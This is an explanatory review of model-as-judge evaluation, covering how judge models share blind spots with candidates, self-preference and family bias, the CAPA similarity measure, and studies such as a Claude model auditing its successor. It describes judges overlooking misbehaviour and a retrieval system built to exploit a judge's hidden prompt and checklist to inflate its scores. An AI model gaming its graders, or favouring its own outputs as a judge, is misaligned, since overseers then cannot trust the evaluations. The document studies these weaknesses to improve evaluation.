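# When a model judges outputs like its own: capability, style, confidence and helpfulness bias

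## What a model judge does and when its use is circular

A model judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Most of the literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers and companies use judges to rank chatbots, compare new versions of a product with old ones, and check for unsafe behaviour before a release. The candidate is the system whose outputs the judge scores. Often the judge and the candidate are the same model, come from the same developer, or were trained towards similar answers. The verdict may then depend partly on this resemblance rather than on the quality of the outputs.

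### From prompt to verdict

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the judging procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the output to be judged, C is the context around it (instructions, criteria, usually the user's question), ⊕ joins the two, P is the model that generates text from the result, and E is the evaluation. In practice, someone writes a template with blanks for the question and answer that asks for, say, an accuracy rating from 1 to 5. A program fills in the blanks, the model writes a reply, and the program extracts the number or label from it. Unless the evaluator adds outside material or gives the judge tools, the verdict depends on the prompt and what the model learned in training.

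Model judges use two main formats. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) defines pointwise judging as scoring one output directly against criteria, and pairwise judging as picking the better of two. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is pointwise. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and at the launch in May 2025 OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met. The score was the points earned divided by the points available.

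Pairwise and pointwise judging both have drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Pointwise scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when the judge changes. In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in under 24%. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and called it a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

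Either format can include a reference answer, a correct answer that the judge sees beside the output. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 with a reference solution. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately and went wrong only when shown the candidates' answers, so inability to solve the problems does not explain all the errors. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) also found that what a judge sees matters. It varied what three judges saw on seven public benchmarks and found that this mattered more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

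Evaluators use model judges mostly because the alternatives are slow or crude. Human experts are expensive and hard to find in the numbers a large evaluation needs. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text, which works badly for open-ended answers. A model judge can score any text and write out reasons for its score. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did a lot to make the practice respectable, but it concerns preference, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Model judges can also be expensive. In one test bed described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversion they checked.

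### A laboratory's model grading its successor

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes an automated audit of the new model's behaviour. An investigator model probes each candidate in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. The judge was Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model of the same line, which was also one of the two investigators. The other investigator was a variant of Claude Mythos 5.

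Anthropic warns that the scores are "valuable primarily for comparing models", citing the mix of scenarios rather than the judge's family. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than another Claude model, Opus 5, and better than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 judged all three, as a fair comparison would require, it gave itself the worst score, so crude favouritism is not the obvious worry. The worry is that Mythos 5 may fail to recognise some kind of misbehaviour. All the Claude models might then show it without being marked down, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

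Anthropic tested for partiality by asking models to grade bad transcripts twice, once told that Claude had written them and once told that another developer's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when the transcripts were attributed to Claude. The test can detect bias towards a name, but because only the name changes, it cannot detect an error that the judge overlooks under both labels.

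### What makes an evaluation circular

In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, the information-retrieval researcher Laura Dietz observes that the judging prompt usually mirrors the prompt that produced the output, and calls the result circularity. A circular judge yields "clean, confident, high numbers" because it shares the blind spots of what it grades. Dietz compares it to a fifth-grader marking their own paper. When a judge catches an error, the score drops and somebody investigates, but errors the judge would also have made raise the score, so they go unnoticed. A high score therefore can't show whether the output is good or the judge has missed its errors.

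Sharing weights is the most obvious way for judging to become circular, but not the only one. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* makes independence a condition of trustworthy judging, and a judge can lose it by sharing a model family, prompts or training signals with the candidate. Developers now also use judges inside their products to reorder search results or filter training data, so a candidate from a different model family can end up tuned to the judge that will score it. Dietz compares this to an evaluator who takes the top 20 results of BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and treats those documents as the relevant ones. BM25 then gets a perfect score regardless of how good its results are.

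An evaluation is circular to the extent that the judge's verdict depends on what it shares with the candidate, whether weights, training data, prompts or training signals. Such circularity is fairly common in careful work. For example, the chatbot test in *Beyond Leaderboards* uses a judge from the same family as one of the models it compares, which the paper records as a limitation. Agreement between related models is weak evidence for the same reason. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that such models may agree because they saw the same benchmark questions in training or inherited the same decision-making habits.

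### Four biases

Resemblance can distort a verdict in at least four ways.

Capability bias is the judge's failure to catch errors that it would make itself. For example, a candidate model might write that a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% is back where it began, although a price of 100 would end at 96. A judge prone to the same mistake marks the answer correct.

A judge with style bias gives extra credit to prose that reads like its own. For example, if two answers give the same correct steps for descaling a kettle, the judge might give a 9 to the one with the headings and cheerful opening line it would have written itself, and a 7 to the plain one.

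A judge with confidence bias rewards an assertive tone. For example, two candidates are asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One answers "1931" and the other answers "I think it was 1932". The judge picks the first answer, although the second is right.

A judge with helpfulness bias favors answers that look useful. For example, when a user asks for a summary of an attachment that never arrived, the judge prefers an answer that makes up a tidy summary to one that points out that there is no attachment.

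Few papers sort the effects this way, and anyone searching the literature will need the other names.

| Bias | What earns the undeserved credit | Names for the same or overlapping effects |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | an error the judge would also make | shared blind spots, knowledge ceiling |
| Style | prose like the judge's own | self-enhancement, self-preference, self-bias, family-bias, familiarity, narcissistic evaluation |
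| Confidence | assertive wording | bias against epistemic markers (words such as "probably") |
| Helpfulness | the look of a complete, willing answer | leniency, overrating |

These terms correspond only loosely to causes. "Self-preference" means that a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, which can result from shared errors or from familiar prose. "Leniency" covers any habit of passing bad work, whatever the cause.

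### General error and own-kind error

Some of a judge's mistakes are general judge error, which occurs no matter who wrote the output or whether it resembles the judge's own. *Beyond Leaderboards* reports that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each one already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

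Own-kind error is the extra error a judge makes when the output comes from itself or a model like it. Suppose a judge passes 20% of the bad answers that unrelated models write, and 35% of equally bad answers from its own family. The 20% is general error and the additional 15 points are own-kind error. Matching the two sets of answers is difficult because their faults have to be equally hard to spot.

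The first attempt to measure the effect on chat assistants with these judges was inconclusive because of that difficulty. Zheng and colleagues called the effect "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, and compared each judge's verdicts with those of people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that their data could not establish the bias. A controlled test would have meant rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that. Later experiments did find self-preference, but the 2023 figures are not evidence for it.

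### What the errors do to a score

Two numbers describe a judge that passes or fails outputs. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. Take 100 answers of which 60 are truly good, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 54 of the good answers. Of the 40 bad ones it fails 32 and lets 8 through. It reports a pass rate of 62%, close to the truth, though only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. In general:

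judged pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts good outputs that pass, and the second counts bad outputs that pass. With a lenient judge that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.3, the same 60% candidate scores 85%, the sort of number Dietz warns about.

A ranking can survive this if the same sensitivity and specificity apply to both candidates. The gap between their judged rates is then the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The order holds as long as that factor is above zero, but the gap shrinks. A true lead of 4 points becomes 2.8 with the first judge and 1 with the lenient one, and random variation can easily hide a 1-point lead. Dietz describes the same shrinking among the best search systems, and adds that it does not depend on the judge and the candidate sharing an architecture.

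Own-kind error is worse for rankings because the judge's error rates differ between the two candidates. If specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.65 for the judge's own family, that family's candidate, with a true rate of 60%, scores 68%. An unrelated candidate with a true rate of 64% scores 64.8% and ranks lower.

General error can also reverse a ranking if one candidate has more of a trait the evaluation over-rewards. HealthBench tends to favour long answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 on the raw score, with answers about 550 characters longer on average. After OpenAI corrects for length, GPT-5.5 trails by 56.5 to 58.3. The rubric may contribute to this length bias as much as the judge does. Extra length sometimes carries useful information, so the corrected ranking is also open to dispute.

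The four biases affect different parts of the formula. Capability bias lowers specificity for shared errors, which inflates the score. It can also lower sensitivity when a better candidate gives a right answer that the judge would have got wrong, which counts against the better model in the ranking. Style bias raises the absolute score of any candidate that writes like the judge, but affects a ranking mainly when the candidates write differently from one another. Confidence bias passes assertive errors and fails correct answers that are hedged, so a candidate's total may rise or fall depending on how assertively it writes, while the ranking shifts towards the more assertive candidate. Helpfulness bias passes invented answers and fails correct refusals, so it inflates the score of a candidate that invents answers and moves it up the ranking past one that admits when it cannot answer.

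*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using a model to judge a model is circular by construction, because the judgement is the same kind of thing as what it is meant to justify, and that neither a better model nor calibration can remove the circularity. This argument has some force against a single unsupported verdict, but it goes too far when applied to measurement. If qualified people label a sample of outputs that represents the candidate under test, an evaluator can use those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then solve the equation for the true rate. The human labels then justify the result, and the judge is a measuring instrument whose error has been estimated.

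Confidence and helpfulness bias are hard to classify as either general or own-kind error. Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences, which is why Zheng and colleagues thought such models could stand in for human raters. If that training teaches models to prefer confident, eager answers, judges from every laboratory may share the bias, and swapping one for another will show no own-kind error. The bias would still favour candidates trained towards the same preference. Suppose two candidates are each right 60% of the time, but one is assertive and the other hedges. A judge with a specificity of 0.8 for both passes 90% of the assertive candidate's good answers and only 60% of the other's. It reports overall pass rates of 62% and 44%, and a second judge with the same bias, from a different company, would confirm the gap.

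## How to measure whether judge and candidate are alike

An evaluator can look for resemblance in the history of the two models or in their answers. History is cheaper to check, and a few questions cover most of it:

- Are the judge and the candidate the same model, or members of the same family?
- Did the candidate's developer train it on text that the judge wrote?
- Did the developer use the judge to filter training data, or does the product use it to rerank results?
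- Did the developer know the judge's prompt or scoring rubric, or use the same template for the candidate?

An evaluator can usually tell from the model names whether the judge and candidate belong to the same family. To find other links, such as shared training data, the evaluator depends on the developer's records, and most developers disclose little about their training data.

### Candidates trained on the judge's outputs

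Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours "students" trained on its own output. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each large model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

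Li and colleagues compared each student's win rate when its own teacher was the judge, a, with its win rate when the rival student's teacher was the judge, b. Their preference leakage score is (a − b) / (a + b), averaged over the two students. If GPT-4o gives its student 62% of the wins and Gemini gives that same student 38%, the student's value in that average is 24%. Both judges see the same answers, so a student that is simply better should do well with both.

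The score between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Between Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. Between GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), which is hard to interpret because the score depends on the difference between the two judges. It would be about zero if neither judge favoured its own student, but also if the judges' preferences were so similar that each favoured the other's student as much as its own.

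Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. They used the GPT and Gemini pair, with Mistral models as the students.

| Source of the student's training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
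| A close relative of the judge (GPT-4o data, GPT-4 Turbo judging) | 8.9% |
| A distant relative of the judge (GPT-4o data, GPT-3.5 Turbo judging) | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation, so a candidate can inherit a judge's habits even if its developer never used that judge. Belonging to the same model family mattered less. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a weaker judge, and a judge that can barely tell two answers apart will score near zero whether or not it is related to the candidate. Family may also matter more among current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, about the same as the 1.22 places for their own answers. However, the family average includes the judges' own answers, so it does not isolate the effect of family.

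The score depended heavily on how the developer used the teacher. It was 23.6% when the developer trained directly on the teacher's answers, 5.2% when the teacher only picked the better of two answers, and −2.7% when the teacher's answers served only as examples in the prompt. The score also rose with the teacher's share of the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the effect vanished. A developer's statement that it used "some" synthetic data therefore gives little indication of how large the bias will be.

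Asking the judge whether it recognises its student does not work either. The three judges did about as well as guessing, while a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right teacher 82.4% of the time, so the text does contain traces of the teacher. Some of these traces are stylistic. In a run with a newer Gemini judge, the GPT and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style.

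These results come from 2024 models with small students, and the smallest students showed the largest scores, so a large candidate may show a lower one. Evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues count three Vicuna models as GPT-4's students. AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as judge, ranked those models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on LMArena. Many other factors could explain a gap that small.

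### Candidates that contain the judge

Researchers usually validate a judge by having it and human assessors rank the same systems. If the rankings match, others use the judge to evaluate new systems. Dietz argues that this success undermines the validation, because developers then build the judge into their products. The products improve by human standards, so the practice spreads. The judge is then scoring outputs it helped to select, but it was validated only on systems without such a component. Dietz calls this a co-adaptation spiral. On this view, a validation holds only for the datasets, human judgements and class of systems used in it.

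*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for the drop, using UMBRELA, a model judge for search results. Earlier studies had compared UMBRELA's ranking of systems with the human ranking and found a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. After researchers used UMBRELA's labels to reorder the systems' documents, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten systems. Ignoring ties, the two rankings had agreed on the order of about 94 in 100 pairs of systems. After the reordering, they agreed on about 82, and on about 69 among the top ten, where people most want to know which system is better.

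*Insider Knowledge* also reports a new experiment with Crucible, a system that retrieves documents and writes a report with citations. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, checks whether each citation supports its sentence and how many "nuggets" the report covers. A nugget is a question with its correct answers. Human assessors wrote 10 to 20 nuggets for each of 19 report requests, without help from a language model. Crucible and the judge both ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Dietz and colleagues then let Crucible use more and more of the judge's secret information.

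Crucible's citation score rose by 18 to 20% when it used the judge's own citation prompt to discard sentences that would have failed. When it was given the human-written checklist of nuggets, it covered 44 to 59% more of them. With both, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The nugget gain is to be expected, since Crucible had seen the checklist. It is more worrying that Crucible predicted some nuggets without seeing them, such as how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Even a human-written checklist protects an evaluation less when a model can predict what is on it.

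It is less clear whether the reports got better. Dietz and colleagues read two versions of one report and disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the filtered citations more. They also entered variants of the system in the 2025 round of TREC, an annual evaluation campaign for search technology. In one track, Auto-ARGUE gave the filtered variants between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support, up from 0.83 without the filter. In another, people checked the citations, and the variants scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks set different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that the judge could no longer tell apart systems that people still could.

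Dietz says that ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts cannot fix this, because developers can build them into their systems too. That seems too strong for hidden labels, since developers can't build in labels they haven't seen, and *Insider Knowledge* itself recommends blind testing. Hidden labels are weaker when a model can guess them. An evaluator can check the records for when the judge was last validated, and whether any of the systems in that validation used a model judge themselves.

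### CAPA: agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Records are often missing, and even when available, they do not show how alike two models are. The alternative is to give both models the same questions and compare their answers.

Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so counting identical answers isn't enough to show that they are alike. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) grouped models by raw agreement, and the strongest ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2) formed a tight cluster. Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet, which is from the same model family. Strong models would cluster like this even if their mistakes had nothing in common.

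Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of questions on which both models choose the same option, right or wrong. It then needs the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options, this is

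expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and land on the same wrong option, assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. CAPA is the excess over this figure, as a share of the largest excess possible:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of zero means the models agree as often as unrelated models would. Scores closer to 1 mean they make the same mistakes, and negative scores mean they agree less often than chance would predict.

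If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, then by chance both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.013, so the expected agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree on 85% of the questions, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.57. If they agree on 68%, CAPA is 0.08.

On 100 questions, the 85% agreement could come from two models that are both right on 73, each right alone on a different 7, and both wrong on the remaining 13, with the same wrong answer on 12 of them. Each model then shares 12 of its 20 errors with the other. The pair with 68% agreement could both be right on 66 questions and share 2 wrong answers. All the models are 80% accurate, so a leaderboard would show no difference between the pairs.

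An older measure, error consistency, counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, so two models that are always wrong in different ways look identical. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Its full version also replaces the chosen option with the probabilities each model gives to all the options. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. For the many commercial models that don't provide these probabilities, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others, as in the example above. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, because under the full version a model that splits its probability among several options scores below 1 even when compared with itself.

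For short free-text answers that a program can match, the second term drops out, because two unrelated models will almost never invent the same wrong answer. Longer texts need a different measure. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the lists of errors that models found when reviewing the same work. Two runs of one model shared 52 to 62% of their findings, and runs of different models shared 37 to 46%. This overlap is a usable substitute, but it isn't corrected for how many errors each model finds.

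CAPA can also make unrelated models look alike, because its chance formula treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose both models get every question right in an easy half of the test and 60% right in a hard half. Each model's overall accuracy is 80%, and CAPA is about 0.15 even if their mistakes in the hard half are independent. A tempting wrong option also raises CAPA. A low positive value therefore doesn't prove that two models are related. It is safer to compute CAPA between the judge and several unrelated models on the same questions and check whether the candidate's value is clearly higher.

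### Do judges give similar models higher scores?

Goel and colleagues built CAPA to measure how alike two models are. They took MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering 14 fields, and kept the 8,707 questions that also make sense without the options. They used multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA between each of 39 models and each of nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The judges also marked each model's free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

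Judges passed a larger share of answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the nine judges. Differences in ability could explain much of this, since a better model passes more often and also agrees more with a capable judge. So Goel and colleagues calculated partial correlations, controlling for the models' multiple-choice accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 0.65 with Llama 3.1 8B. All were statistically significant, though the result for Llama 3.3 70B only barely was (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60).

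In the regressions, between two equally accurate models, the one whose CAPA with the judge was 0.1 higher scored roughly 4 to 11 points more, depending on the judge.

In the paper's lead example, Qwen 2.5 72B, as judge, passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge reversed their order. However, an appendix notes that the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models did unusually well on free-text answers compared with their multiple-choice results. The judge may therefore have been right to pass more of the small model's answers than its multiple-choice score would suggest. The same doubt applies to the partial correlations, which also use multiple-choice accuracy as a proxy for the quality of free-text answers.

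Goel and colleagues also state that they have shown only a correlation. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that. I would not reject the result for this reason.

The association holds for judges from four model families. Strong free-text answers from Qwen and Gemma models would not obviously produce it for the Llama and Mistral judges.

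### Current models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Goel and colleagues did find that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each band.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that this has continued. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With two options and equal accuracies, this correlation equals CAPA computed from the chosen options, so it is high by the standard of the worked example. Across a wider group of frontier models, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between a frontier model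 and a small open-weight one, the correlation was 0.07. For these models, capability is a good predictor of whose errors will coincide, while company is almost no help. However, the small models are much worse judges, so choosing one for its independence means accepting less accurate judgments.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. They divide the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. In the worked example, that is 12 out of 27 for the similar pair and 2 out of 34 for the other. They then subtract a chance level estimated from how often other models give the same wrong answer, which handles tempting options better than CAPA does. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs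 whose open-ended answers were close in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers were far apart (0.141 against 0.139). An evaluator therefore can't tell whether two models make the same errors by comparing the content of their everyday answers.

Many judging tasks have no right answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and measured how much the rankings overlapped beyond what sentence position and length would produce. The overlap was typically 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. It was 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, about three quarters of the 0.272 between two runs of GPT-5.4. Rival models now seem to rank similar sentences as important, a likeness that CAPA on exam questions would miss.

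### From likeness to bias

The same similarity figure can accompany a serious bias or none, depending on how the judge grades. If the judge solves each question itself and passes a candidate only when their answers match, the candidate's pass rate equals the observed agreement. In the worked example, two candidates that are both right 80% of the time would then score 85% and 68%. If the judge instead has a reliable answer key and follows it, both would score 80%, although their CAPA values would still be 0.57 and 0.08.

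Real evaluations vary in the same way. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored the behaviour of Claude and other models on a five-point scale and gave Claude models 0.34 points more than other models. But GPT-5.2 gave them 0.39 more and Gemini 3 Pro 0.35 more. After correcting for how each judge used the scale, having a judge from the same family gave a model an advantage of 0.01 points. By contrast, in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 3 Pro, a model from its own family, safe in 26% of cases, while GPT-4o rated it safe in 18%. Both rated Claude Opus 4.5 safe in 40%. The audit covered 150 responses, so the 8-point gap between the judges on Gemini 3 Pro is at most 12 verdicts.

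Outside judges are not a substitute for gold labels either. Errors are correlated among frontier models, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may share Claude's blind spots. High similarity between judge and candidate is a good reason to collect gold labels for the candidate's own outputs, but it is not enough to determine whether the score needs correcting or by how much.

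## How to tell favouritism from a deserved preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right. If a strong model competes with a weak one and gives itself 90% of the wins, that is favouritism only if it deserved fewer. Measuring favouritism therefore requires estimating how many wins the model deserved. The easiest way is to use the opinions of other judges. Gold labels take more effort, and the most demanding design uses them but also checks, as a control, whether the judge is just as wrong about other models' answers.

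### The same answer before different judges

In the cheapest design, every model answers every question and every model judges all the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did this with eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question, in random order and without names, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 8. The main measure is

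Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

Both terms concern the same answer, so a model does not get a high value just for writing well. The average value was +1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges had positive values.

| Judge | Its answers' rank from outside judges | Their rank from the judge itself | Answer Rank Bias |
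|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

(The two columns of ranks follow from the published biases and from how often each judge placed its own answer above a rival's.)

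Simpler measures would have been misleading. Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the outside judges also ranked it first overall, so that preference may be at least partly deserved. Raw scores can also mislead, because a model that marks its own answers strictly can still favour them over others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals.

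The most important confound in Answer Rank Bias is noise. A judge that ranks at random puts its own answers at 4.5 on average. Outside judges put Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at 7.0, so Qwen would show its entire bias of +0.32 if it ranked the answers to one question in eight at random and otherwise agreed with the others. Noise in the outside rankings also pulls the best answers toward the middle, so Opus 5 may put its answers first because they are the best and it is a better judge than the rest. Neither explanation works for answers that outside judges place near the middle. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore the most convincing case of favouritism, because it put its own answers at 1.7 when the others put them at 4.7.

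Sol's ranking might still reflect some merit in its answers that physicians would recognise but the other judges miss. The physicians' review was incomplete when the study appeared, so nobody yet knows which ranking is closer to clinical opinion.

The ranking format also inflates the figure a little. When an outside judge moves its own answer up, it pushes down the answer being measured. If all eight judges favour themselves equally, a bias of 1.22 means each lifts its own answer by about 1.07 places (1.22 × 7/8).

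Hiding the authors' names, the obvious precaution, did not prevent the bias of 1.22. When the researchers repeated the ranking on 200 questions with every answer correctly labelled, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so the judges must be reacting mainly to something in the text. The scoring criteria were not responsible either. The main test asked for marks on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and when the researchers dropped these criteria on 100 questions, the bias was 1.26.

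In a second test, each model played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. The judges ranked the transcripts after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, about half the figure for single answers, with no clear trend as the consultations got longer. Sol's bias fell from 2.94 to an average of 0.89. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it from scores on another.

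### Preference for the whole family

The medical study's figure for family preference, 1.27 places, averages a judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for its sibling's. Some algebra separates the two. Let S be the number of places by which a judge ranks its own answer higher than judges from other families do, and C the same figure for its sibling's answer. If the family average weights the two equally, as it appears to, then (S + C) / 2 = 1.27. The seven other judges in Answer Rank Bias include the sibling, so S − C/7 = 1.22. Solving these equations gives S = 1.39 and C = 1.16. On these figures, replacing a judge with another model from the same family removes very little favouritism.

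*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family, with no judge scoring its own text. It used older open models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

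Comparing how different judges rate the same candidate is a better test of favouritism than comparing how one judge rates different candidates. In their paper, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. The advantage is 7.6 points in both cases, and it averaged 6.7 points across the four families (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other candidates makes Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4 points). That comparison mostly measures quality, and its results correlated at 0.95 with how strong the four candidates were.

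Random verdicts would give any candidate 50%, so noise could produce Yi's result. It could not produce Gemma's, because Gemma's answers won 54.3% of the time when a judge from their own family scored them and 45.9% with the other judges. Awuni and colleagues also had verdicts on which two human annotators agreed for 248 of the comparisons. Adding these to their statistical model barely changed the family effect (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382), so quality as people saw it does not explain the preference. This check is fairly weak, since the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled. Much of the effect was correlated with how predictable the text was to the judge, a possible cause that belongs under style bias.

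### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to avoid human labels is to test the judge only on answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers from 20 models from 0 to 10, at a cost of $77.81. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that contained none of its answers. To keep out judges that guess, they excluded any that picked the clearly better answer less than 80% of the time in a separate test.

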